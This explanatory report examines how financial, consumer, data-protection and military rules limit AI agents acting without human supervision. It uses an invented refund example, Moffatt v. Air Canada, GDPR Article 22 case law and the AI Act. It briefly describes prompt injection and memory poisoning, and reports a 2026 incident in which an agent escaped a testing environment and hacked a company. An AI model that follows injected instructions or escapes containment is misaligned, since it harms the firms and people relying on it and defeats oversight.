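# How far AI agents may act without human supervision under financial, health and defence rules

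## What is an AI agent, and what can a rule mean by "human oversight"?

An AI agent is software that uses a generative model (one that produces new text or code, like the models behind ChatGPT and Claude) to plan a task, and then carries out the plan through other software. It can look up records, fill in forms, send messages and move money. Agents were almost absent from surveys of financial firms in 2024. By 2026, more than half of the firms that responded were piloting or deploying them, according to *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK. Most of those deployments were narrow and kept a person overseeing the work.

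The caution comes from law and supervision as well as from doubts about the technology. Many of the texts that bind or advise banks, hospitals and armed forces call for some form of "human oversight". That phrase covers several quite different arrangements, and "agent" is about as imprecise.

### What counts as an agent

Lassiter and Bent's *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveyed how researchers define and test agents and found no standard definition. Developers also disagree. OpenAI stresses that an agent accomplishes tasks independently on the user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the language model directs its own steps and tool use. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written for FINRA, the regulator of US brokerage firms, describes agents as systems that plan, decide and act "without predefined rules or logic programming".

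The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, offers another definition in its June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its glossary describes agentic AI as systems that perform long, complex tasks, often with limited human oversight. Including oversight in the definition partly answers the question of how much oversight an agent should have. It is therefore clearer to define an AI agent as a system that uses a generative model to plan and acts through software tools to reach a goal, whether a person checks every step or none.

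Three older technologies do part of this job. A plain chatbot produces words, and a person decides what to do with them. A fixed automation script acts, but only by following steps a programmer wrote beforehand. A predictive model produces an estimate, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent, and a person or other software acts on it. Financial firms have used scripts and predictive models for years, and Mills notes that many of these systems behaved predictably once running.

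Agents are less predictable. The FSB describes a financial institution that paired an agent with a language model to work out which steps to take. The tasks were few and simple, yet an error by the model could lead the agent to duplicate a task, do things in the wrong order or act outside its permitted range. An engineer can find the faulty line in a script that pays the same refund twice, but if an agent makes that mistake, it may not recur when the engineer reruns the case.

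Mills points out that vendors also apply the word "agentic" to old rules-based workflows that have little real autonomy. He distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a lender's computers already assess loan applications automatically, switching to a newer model takes no decision away from anyone. Computers could therefore already do some work without a person, but agents can do so in work that used to need judgement about what to do next.

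### One refund, step by step

In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, lists refunds among the jobs that businesses might give to agents. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), an agent usually assesses a goal, breaks it into subtasks, plans, retrieves data and takes actions such as making a payment. In an invented example, a customer writes to an online shop late on a Saturday to say that a £60 kettle arrived cracked and to ask for a refund.

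1. *Set-up.* Weeks earlier, the shop's staff wrote the agent's instructions, gave it the refund policy and connected it to the order database, the mailbox and the payment system. People have the most control here. If they leave out the payment system, the agent can prepare a refund but can never pay one.
2. *Plan.* The agent reads the message and lists what it will do: find the order, compare the date with the policy, look at the photograph, check for earlier claims, settle the outcome, pay, reply. A person could read this plan before anything happens.
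3. *Tool calls.* The agent sends a request to the order database and gets the record back. Suppose the record shows that an outside seller shipped the kettle. The agent then has to look for a different policy and change its plan, although no programmer wrote that branch. A person could watch these calls as they happen.
4. *Payment instruction.* The agent composes an order to return £60 to the customer's card. This is the last point at which a person can prevent a mistake. Afterwards someone has to repair it.
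5. *Payment.* The money moves.
6. *Record and reply.* The agent informs the customer and logs what it did. Staff can read the log on Monday, and the customer can complain if the answer was no.

The software does not determine at which of these points a person is involved. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, while a crude one that does sums in the background all day has a lot. If this is right, a better model does not by itself make an agent more autonomous, and a regulator can limit autonomy without judging how good the model is.

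### Who can make a person compulsory

The shop's freedom to choose depends on its compliance regime, which consists of the laws, binding rules, supervisory guidance and enforcement practice that apply to it. The consequences for an organisation depend on which of these it ignores.

Statute, which a legislature passes, is at the top. In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act gives the CMA direct powers to enforce consumer law. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) understands the CMA's position to be that these powers cover what an AI agent does just as they cover what staff do. A shop can be fined if its agent refuses refunds that the law guarantees.

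Binding rules come next, which a regulator or a body like FINRA writes under statutory authority. Legislatures do not vote on each rule, but a firm that breaks one risks fines, limits on its business or, at worst, the loss of its permission to trade.

Supervisory guidance is a regulator's statement of what it expects, and departing from it does not in itself break the law. But a supervisor may ask the firm to explain itself, and if something goes wrong the firm will want to show that its own method met the binding duty behind the guidance. The weight given to guidance in such a dispute varies between countries and regulators. Some regulatory texts have even less force. Ruppert, for example, states in a disclaimer that the FINRA post creates no new requirements and relieves firms of no existing ones. The CMA's guidance on agents, by contrast, explains a statute. A shop may disregard the advice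 on how to train an agent, but the CMA warns that the shop is responsible if the agent then does something illegal.

Voluntary standards carry no legal penalty. The FSB mentions one of them, ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, as a source of assurance about suppliers, because certification requires an outside audit. A supplier that falls short does not get the certificate and may lose a customer. If it promised certification in a contract, it may also have breached that contract.

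Organisations add policies of their own, often stricter than anything above, and staff can easily mistake a house rule for the law.

The two documents that supply much of the current vocabulary of oversight are both non-binding. The FSB calls its practices a menu, says it does not intend to set an international standard, and reminds firms that following the menu does not excuse them from local law. Mills makes recommendations that the FCA's board and executive may accept or reject. The law firm Skadden expects the FSB's practices to influence supervisors (*The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*, 2026), but a bank that organises oversight differently has not broken a law for that reason alone.

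### Six forms of oversight

The FSB lists six common forms and acknowledges that there are others. *Human-in-the-loop* means a person approves every decision the AI makes. The FSB suggests it where accuracy matters more than speed, such as when approving a health insurance claim. In the kettle case, the payment would wait until a clerk approved it.

Under *human-on-the-loop* oversight, the system acts alone and a person steps in periodically or when necessary. In the FSB's example, a chatbot handles routine enquiries, and software alerts a member of staff when a customer sounds frustrated or the volume of requests grows too large. There may be nobody watching between alerts, even though the term suggests that someone is. A regulator who wants continuous attention would have to ask for it explicitly.

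Despite its name, *AI-in-the-loop* oversight keeps people in control. They use AI to help them monitor, for instance by responding to automated alerts. A second system might alert a clerk that refunds to one address had tripled in a week. The FSB expects firms to need such help as they run more AI systems than their staff can follow.

Under *human-in-command*, a less direct form of oversight, people decide how much autonomy the system gets, set its limits and manage its overall effect, without reviewing each action. The FSB intends this form for highly autonomous systems and specifically names agents. For the shop, it means the work done at set-up and the duty to revisit it.

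The remaining two can accompany any of the others. A *kill switch* lets people shut the system down completely, as firms can do with trading algorithms, or hand its work back to people in stages. It can prevent further refunds but does not reverse those already made. *Contestability* lets people affected by a decision, such as a customer who suspects bias in a loan refusal, appeal to a human and obtain redress. It only catches errors that harm the customer, because someone who gets nothing for a cracked kettle will probably appeal, while someone who gets £600 probably will not.

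The FSB counts oversight as meaningful only when people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Mills likewise thinks it is not enough for a firm to report that someone is "in the loop", and that the firm must decide what that person is expected to do, what information they receive and when they can step in.

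### Five roles for the person

The FSB's terms describe controls, whereas Mills describes the job left for a human, using a spectrum of five roles taken from Feng, McDonald and Zhang. A human could have any of these roles in handling the same refund.

| Role of the person | Division of work in the Mills Review | The kettle refund |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI is a tool that helps on demand | A clerk handles the claim and asks the AI to summarise the refund policy |
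| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | The AI finds the order, the clerk judges the photograph, and they work out the reply between them |
| Consultant | The AI recommends; the person decides or gives guidance | The AI compares a refund with a replacement and recommends the refund; the clerk chooses |
| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions; the person authorises key steps | The AI fills in the £60 payment and the clerk approves it |
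| Observer | The AI acts within limits set in advance; the person monitors outcomes | The AI pays; the clerk looks over the day's refunds and intervenes if something is off |

Mills describes the consultant role, in the middle of the table, in two different ways. The summary says that the human consultant decides, but elsewhere Mills says that the consultant only gives guidance while the AI leads. The second description is closer to the source, Feng and colleagues, where the agent plans and does the work over long stretches and consults the user for preferences and direction. In the shop example, the clerk would decide the kettle case under the first description. Under the second, the clerk would mention that the firm prefers replacements in December and leave the rest to the agent. A policy that uses the term "consultant" should specify which role it means.

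"Approver" can describe two quite different arrangements. If the clerk must clear every refund, this is human-in-the-loop. But the approver Feng and colleagues describe hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, and the user can list in advance which actions need consent. This is conditional autonomy, in which the agent acts alone unless an approval trigger applies, such as an amount or a type of action. The FSB's final guidance of October 2026 calls on firms to set these triggers according to risk, as The Express Tribune reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

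Some triggers are more dependable than others. According to Feng and colleagues, how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action is an open problem. A limit of, say, £100 avoids this problem because the payment system can enforce it regardless of how the model assesses the claim. An instruction to ask about "unusual" refunds is less dependable because it relies on the judgement of the model it is meant to check.

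The observer's powers also differ. In the original framework, an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Mills's observer steps in when the system moves outside agreed limits, which is much closer to human-on-the-loop.

It also matters who fills the role. In some of Mills's examples, the customer is the approver and authorises each step as an agent switches savings accounts. This protects the customer's wishes, but it would do little for a shop worried about paying out too much in refunds, because few customers would turn one down.

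### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

Suppose the agent pays the refund for the kettle at eleven on Saturday night, while the staff are asleep. People might call that payment unsupervised because nobody approved it, because nobody was monitoring the agent, or because nobody answers for the result. A firm can change one of these without changing the others. It could hire a night clerk to watch the refunds go out, which adds monitoring but not approval. It could require staff to click to approve every payment and still have no one responsible for noticing that the agent has been misreading the policy since March.

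Approval and monitoring are design choices, and the non-binding texts leave room to relax both, but they leave much less room to relax accountability. The FSB accepts that machines may do most of the active monitoring, but holds that institutions and individuals remain ultimately accountable. The CMA takes a similar position in consumer law. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, a business is responsible for what its agent does as it would be for an employee's actions, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The shop is therefore responsible for the Saturday refund even if nobody was monitoring the agent. The shop's liability does not settle whether a named individual inside it is also accountable.

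## Why do regulators want a person to answer for what an agent does?

The online shop has to answer for a refund that its agent paid while the staff were asleep. Regulators have four main reasons for wanting a person or firm to answer for what an agent does. A penalty has to fall on someone. People harmed by a decision need an explanation and a way to appeal. Tests of a generative model may not predict how it behaves later. And some actions happen too fast for anyone to correct, or cannot be undone. Only the need to prevent irreversible harm directly supports requiring a person to approve an action before it takes effect.

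### A penalty has to fall on someone

Regulators enforce rules by fining, suspending, banning and sometimes prosecuting those who break them. These penalties take away something the wrongdoer values, such as money, a licence or liberty, and give others a reason to take more care. An agent owns no money and holds no licence. If shutting it down also takes away nothing it values, a rule that bound only the agent would have no force, and the duty has to fall on a person or a company.

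Philosophers have debated the military version of this problem, which The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) considers docking a machine's wages, restraining it or destroying it, and concludes that none of these would be punishment unless the machine could suffer in a way that people found morally compelling. A financial regulator does not need to settle whether a machine can suffer, because it can fine the company. Companies do not suffer, but fines work on them because managers respond by changing how the company operates, including how it sets up its agents.

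Regulators also worry that firms will blame the software. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the US regulator of national banks, raised this concern in a 2024 speech, *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*. GRIP's *Shared responsibility key to developing the trust we need in AI* reports him as saying that AI makes it easier to disclaim responsibility for bad outcomes than any other recent technology. A bank can blame the supplier's model, while the supplier blames the bank's instructions. The FSB draft warns that automated marketing and advice may make it less clear who is responsible and delay supervisors in finding misconduct. Naming the responsible party in advance makes these excuses harder to use. Naming a firm is enough for this purpose, though some regimes, such as the UK's Senior Managers Regime, also attach duties to named executives.

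### Reasons and an appeal

To contest a refused loan, a customer needs to know what the lender relied on and who can change the result. The FSB notes that customers may be unable to understand or challenge a decision if the firm does not adequately disclose AI's role in it. Agents make this harder because, as Ruppert warns, their multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace. A model will produce an explanation on request, but this too is generated text and may not match what led to the decision.

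Sparrow applies the same thought to war, where grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and why it happened. In both settings, the argument requires someone who can explain the decision and, where still possible, reverse it. This person needs access to the records and the authority to overrule the agent, but can become involved after the event and need not have approved the action.

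### Tests may not predict later behaviour

Testing a product before use relies on it behaving the same way once customers have it. An agent may not, partly because generative models usually produce text with some randomness. Suppliers also change their models, and the FSB warns that they may do so without adequate notice and that going back to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible.

Agents also read text from strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, a technique called prompt injection. An attacker can also plant false material in the agent's stored memory to influence what it does weeks later. No test can include every message someone might send.

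The FSB's final guidance drops a draft suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees". Firms should instead recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reported. This matters for supervision because a manager who has watched a new clerk handle fifty claims sensibly has good reason to expect the same of the next one, but has less reason to expect it of an agent. The newspaper also cites a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

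So someone must keep watching the agent after launch, with the power to stop it or narrow its access. Having a person approve every action gives incomplete protection, because a forged invoice that fools the agent may also fool a clerk who sees only the invoice and the agent's summary of it. A firm may get more protection from new tests after every change, a contract that fixes the model version, and least privilege, which means giving the agent only the access its task needs.

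### Fast actions that nobody can undo

Monitoring protects people only if someone notices an error in time and can repair it. The FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal, that the risks can materialise very quickly, and that people may find it impossible to override or remedy what the agent has done. If an action could cause permanent harm, such as a patient's death, the check has to happen before the agent acts. This is true even when liability is clear, because compensation cannot undo the harm.

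Speed complicates the argument. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias observes that people cannot supervise a machine in real time if it handles too many variables too quickly. His example is software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building. Sparrow expects the same problem in air combat, where there may come to be less time for a decision than a human needs.

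Human approval suits actions that are irreversible but can wait. A company about to wire its reserves abroad can wait ten minutes while someone checks the account number. If an action has to finish in milliseconds, people can only set limits beforehand or decide not to delegate it.

### From accountability to approval

Existing law can hold people accountable for acts they did not approve. An employer may have to pay for harm caused by a delivery driver's careless turn, and under the doctrine of command responsibility a military commander can answer for crimes they failed to prevent. So even if someone must be accountable for everything an agent does, it doesn't follow that someone must approve each action.

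*Moral responsibility and autonomous technologies* distinguishes causal, moral and role responsibility, which makes the mistake easier to see. Roughly, causal responsibility concerns what caused an outcome, moral responsibility concerns who deserves praise or blame for it, and role responsibility concerns whose job it is to deal with it. A head of payments can have role responsibility for a refund they never saw.

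Hsu's advice to banks relies on this kind of accountability. According to Banking Dive, Hsu described AI as first producing inputs for human decisions, then working as a co-pilot, and finally acting as an agent that executes decisions. He advised banks to put "clear and effective gates" between these phases and to settle controls and accountability before opening each gate. People approve an increase in autonomy at each gate but do not have to approve every transaction that follows.

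### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small Canadian case, the Civil Resolution Tribunal made the airline pay for a chatbot's statement that, as far as the record shows, no employee had approved. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

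Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights there and back, and applied for the reduction within a week of the first booking. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 a human representative of Air Canada reviewed the complaint and admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still did not get the refund.

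Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

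Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot gave a misleading answer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt reasonably relied on the answer and lost money by doing so. The airline cited its contract terms in its defence but did not produce them. Rivers awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

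The ruling did not depend on whether any employee had seen the chatbot's answer beforehand, but it has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Lerners LLP's *It was my chatbot not me* explains that the tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000. The chatbot also only gave information, whereas an agent might have issued the refund itself. Because the claim was for negligence, a company that proved it had tested its software carefully might have a defence that Air Canada did not try.

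### Duties that belong to a licensed individual

Accountability does require a person's approval where the law reserves an act to a licensed individual. If a statute lets only licensed clinicians prescribe a certain drug, a hospital cannot comply by letting an agent prescribe it and promising to pay for any mistakes, because nobody with the authority to prescribe has done so. The licence certifies one person's training and fitness, and it protects patients only if that person exercises the judgement. A clinician who signs off on decisions they never considered may lose the licence.

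How much human approval the law requires depends on its wording. A duty to sign or prescribe applies to each document, while a duty to supervise may allow a professional to write a protocol and review a sample of cases. The legislature that reserved the act can also open it to others. In these cases, approval is required because the legislature has chosen who may act, which is a separate question from who pays for any harm afterwards.

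### The responsibility gap

So far the argument has assumed that it is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does. Matthias, who worked as a programmer before turning to philosophy, denies that this is always so:

1. People can justly hold someone responsible for an act only if that person had control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
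2. With ordinary machines, someone has control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers if it works as specified and the manufacturer answers if it does not.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use develops behaviour that neither of them could predict.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody had enough control to deserve the blame.

Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. In one example, a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which proves expensive, but the manufacturer could not have foreseen or prevented that particular delay.

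In a footnote, Matthias dismisses expert sign-off as a "trivial solution" to the gap. The footnote's example is a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. If every such machine could have an expert beside it, Matthias argues, nobody would need the machine. That claim is too broad, because checking an answer often takes less time than producing one. The argument is stronger for an agent whose main value is that it works when no one is available.

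Sparrow imagines a war crime in which an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The programmers may have disclosed the risk, and they could not control choices the machine made from its own experience. Sparrow likens blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander ordered the mission but did not choose the target. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because no one can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to escape their commanders' control but too little to bear the blame. He concludes that using these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each death.

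Sparrow accepts that having a human approve each lethal decision would avoid the dilemma for a time, but expects military competition to erode this practice. A version of the problem also remains even with human approval. A pilot who fires at what an AI display has labelled an enemy is relying on a judgement that the pilot did not make and may have had no time to check.

Several writers have replied that someone must be responsible, but that this does not rule out autonomous weapons. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. That person's consent removes some of the unfairness of holding them responsible. The proposal is most convincing if they can also delay or cancel the deployment, since otherwise they have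 merely volunteered to take the blame. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further, arguing that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

Another reply is that the lift's maker had control earlier, when it chose to sell a lift that would sometimes err, even if it could not foresee the particular failure. Matthias concedes that a maker who hid such dangers might be responsible for selling the lift. Rivers similarly faulted Air Canada for its lack of care over the chatbot's accuracy, without asking whether it could have predicted the one wrong sentence. Insurance can still compensate the victim when no one was careless or deserves blame. The tribunal's ruling fits a family of responses that Gunkel (2017) calls "instrumentalism 2.0", which continues to treat robots as tools and people as responsible for them. Gunkel also considers machine ethics, which would hold the machines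 themselves responsible, and hybrid responsibility, which spreads responsibility across people and machines.

The argument also fits today's agents imperfectly. Most do not retrain themselves as they work, although their stored notes and the text they read do change their behaviour. Sparrow is also concerned with autonomous machines that have goals of their own. Sparrow allows that a commander may answer for a merely unpredictable weapon, as for artillery shells that land off target. A refund agent is much more like the artillery, because the shop that switches it on accepts the risk of some bad payments and can reduce that risk by capping the amounts.

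### Blame without control

Matthias and Sparrow feared that nobody could fairly take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents in which people took the blame anyway. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a system they had little power to control, which protects the technology's reputation.

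Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that were cooling the reactor, but they were acting on wrong information because a valve had jammed open and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Headlines blamed human error. Certification can also shift blame onto a person. In discussing the Air France crash of 2009, which killed 228 people, Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed by that standard.

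The case closest to an AI agent is the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software misclassified the pedestrian, and Volvo's built-in safety features were off while that software was driving. The safety driver may also have been looking at a phone. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

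A rule that someone must approve every action can make a person answerable for mistakes they had little chance of catching. If a clerk has to approve hundreds of refunds a day from the agent's summaries alone, the firm can later show that the clerk approved each mistaken one. The FSB lists the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight as one of the misconceptions that undermine oversight.

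Elish states two limits to the objection. First, moral crumple zones do not form around every automated system. When the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the technicians could not have known, and after months of inquiry the blame fell on the manufacturer. Second, Elish studied public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability. In Moffatt's case, the company was held liable, and the ruling blamed no individual employee.

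Elish's cases are evidence against oversight that exists in name only. An approver has some real control if they see the original evidence, have time to read it and can refuse without penalty, although how many errors such people catch has to be measured. The firm must also remain liable for what the approver approves. Otherwise it gains by keeping the approver in place even when the checks achieve nothing.

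## When do EU and UK laws entitle people to human involvement in a decision?

European law distinguishes to some extent between human approvers with real control and those with only a nominal role. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, restricts important decisions about people that are made without human involvement. The UK kept the same rule after Brexit and relaxed it in February 2026. The EU's AI Act requires certain systems to allow human oversight, but its oversight duties will not apply before December 2027. All three laws let an agent decide alone in some cases, and the human involvement they guarantee often comes only after the decision, when the person affected asks for it.

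### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, treats this right as a prohibition. An organisation can therefore break the rule even if nobody has objected, as the court explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

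The rule applies when three conditions hold:

- *There is a decision.* The GDPR does not define the word, and the court reads it broadly.
- *Automated processing alone produced it.* This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things like someone's health, finances or reliability. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, explains "automated" as "without human intervention", which leaves open how much a human has to do.
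- *It has a serious effect.* A legal effect changes someone's rights or duties, as when an authority withdraws a benefit. A "similarly significant" effect matters about as much to the person even if their legal position stays the same. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and of online recruiting without any human intervention.

The rule protects individuals, so it does not normally cover an agent that pays a supplier's invoice or moves a bank's reserves between accounts, however large the sum. As worded, it also covers decisions in a person's favour, so a bank that lets its agent approve loans alone and sends only the refusals to staff still needs a legal basis for the automated approvals.

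An organisation may automate a significant decision if one of three exceptions applies: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide the same three rights. The FSB calls this contestability, and it allows the agent to act before a human is involved.

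If a decision is based on health data or other sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or trade union membership, the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, not just a contract.

The contract exception is the one lenders would most like to use, but its limits are uncertain. A bank could argue that it needs automation to answer thousands of applications cheaply. An applicant could reply that banks lent money for centuries without automation, so it cannot be necessary. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in the lenders' favour, so that a decision can qualify even if a human could have taken it. An early compromise text among member states dropped this change, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital rights group. The Council of the EU announced its agreed position on the wider package on 21 October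 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), and White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. The existing Article 22 remains the law until those negotiations end.

### SCHUFA and the score that was already a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA case, was the CJEU's first chance to interpret Article 22 (Verfassungsblog, *To Score Is to Decide*, 2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman, identified as OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA scores how likely people are to repay by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics.

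OQ asked SCHUFA for her data and wanted it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

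The CJEU held that SCHUFA made an automated decision when it produced the score, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The ruling relies on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also worried that people would lack protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the statute regulated how firms use scores, not how agencies create them.

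The judges did not have to decide how much a bank employee must do before the bank's own decision stops being "solely" automated, because they treated an earlier stage, which involved no human, as the decision.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month phone contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. The agency told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

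An Austrian court found that the agency had not properly explained its logic, and CK then tried to enforce that ruling. An expert appointed by the enforcing court thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value.

The CJEU instead required the company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Neither a complex formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible, according to the full judgment, published by the legal database BAILII. The judges suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the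 information contains trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a rule.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for agents, given that the reasons a model offers may not be the real ones. A bank that lets the model weigh the whole file as it likes may be unable to give the explanation CK was owed. The bank has a better chance if the agent collects the documents and passes the figures to a fixed scoring model, because staff can then change one figure and see whether the answer changes. (US credit law also makes lenders give reasons for a refusal.)

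The CJEU treated the refusal as an Article 22 decision without discussing whether such a cheap contract was significant enough. A decision may therefore fall under Article 22 even if it involves only a small sum.

### The UK's looser rule

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, the law firm Hogan Lovells counts the new rules among the most significant departures from the EU's GDPR since Brexit. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Erskine-Fox, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" and notes that it does not apply to decisions made before it took effect.

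A UK lender that uses ordinary financial data no longer needs to fit one of three exceptions to let an agent refuse loans alone. The lender must tell applicants about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and give them access to human intervention.

For health and other sensitive data, Parliament kept something close to the old prohibition. An organisation may automate a significant decision that relies even partly on such data only in two situations. The first is when the decision is based entirely on data that the person has explicitly agreed to let the organisation use. The second is when the decision is necessary for a contract, or required or authorised by law, and also serves a substantial public interest with a basis in law. A private clinic could not let an agent read patients' records and decide alone whom to accept for surgery merely because this was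 quicker.

This restriction may affect lenders too. An agent that reads an applicant's bank statements may see payments to a fertility clinic or a trade union, and the stricter rule may apply if those payments influence the result. The simplest precaution is to apply the principle of least privilege and withhold such entries from the agent.

The UK Act also states a test that the EU text lacks: a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can specify what does or does not count as meaningful through regulations that Parliament must approve. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance on 31 March 2026.

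The same Act uses a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who could have intervened but never did would therefore be enough to keep a decision outside that definition, whereas a bank clerk who behaved the same way would probably not count as meaningfully involved.

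### Article 14 of the AI Act, clause by clause

The GDPR regulates decisions about individuals, whatever technology produces them. The AI Act regulates AI systems, and places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it in its work. Article 14 deals with human oversight and has five paragraphs, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out as amended in July 2026:

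1. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. It has to allow for foreseeable misuse as well as intended use.
3. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
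4. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits and monitor it for anomalies; stay aware of automation bias; interpret its output correctly; decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
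5. If the system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

Only the fifth paragraph expressly requires people to approve an output before anyone acts on it, and it applies to one use of AI. That makes it hard to read the same requirement into the rest of the article. The fourth paragraph is about what overseers are able to do, so someone who monitors an agent's loan refusals and can reverse any of them might satisfy it without having seen most of them.

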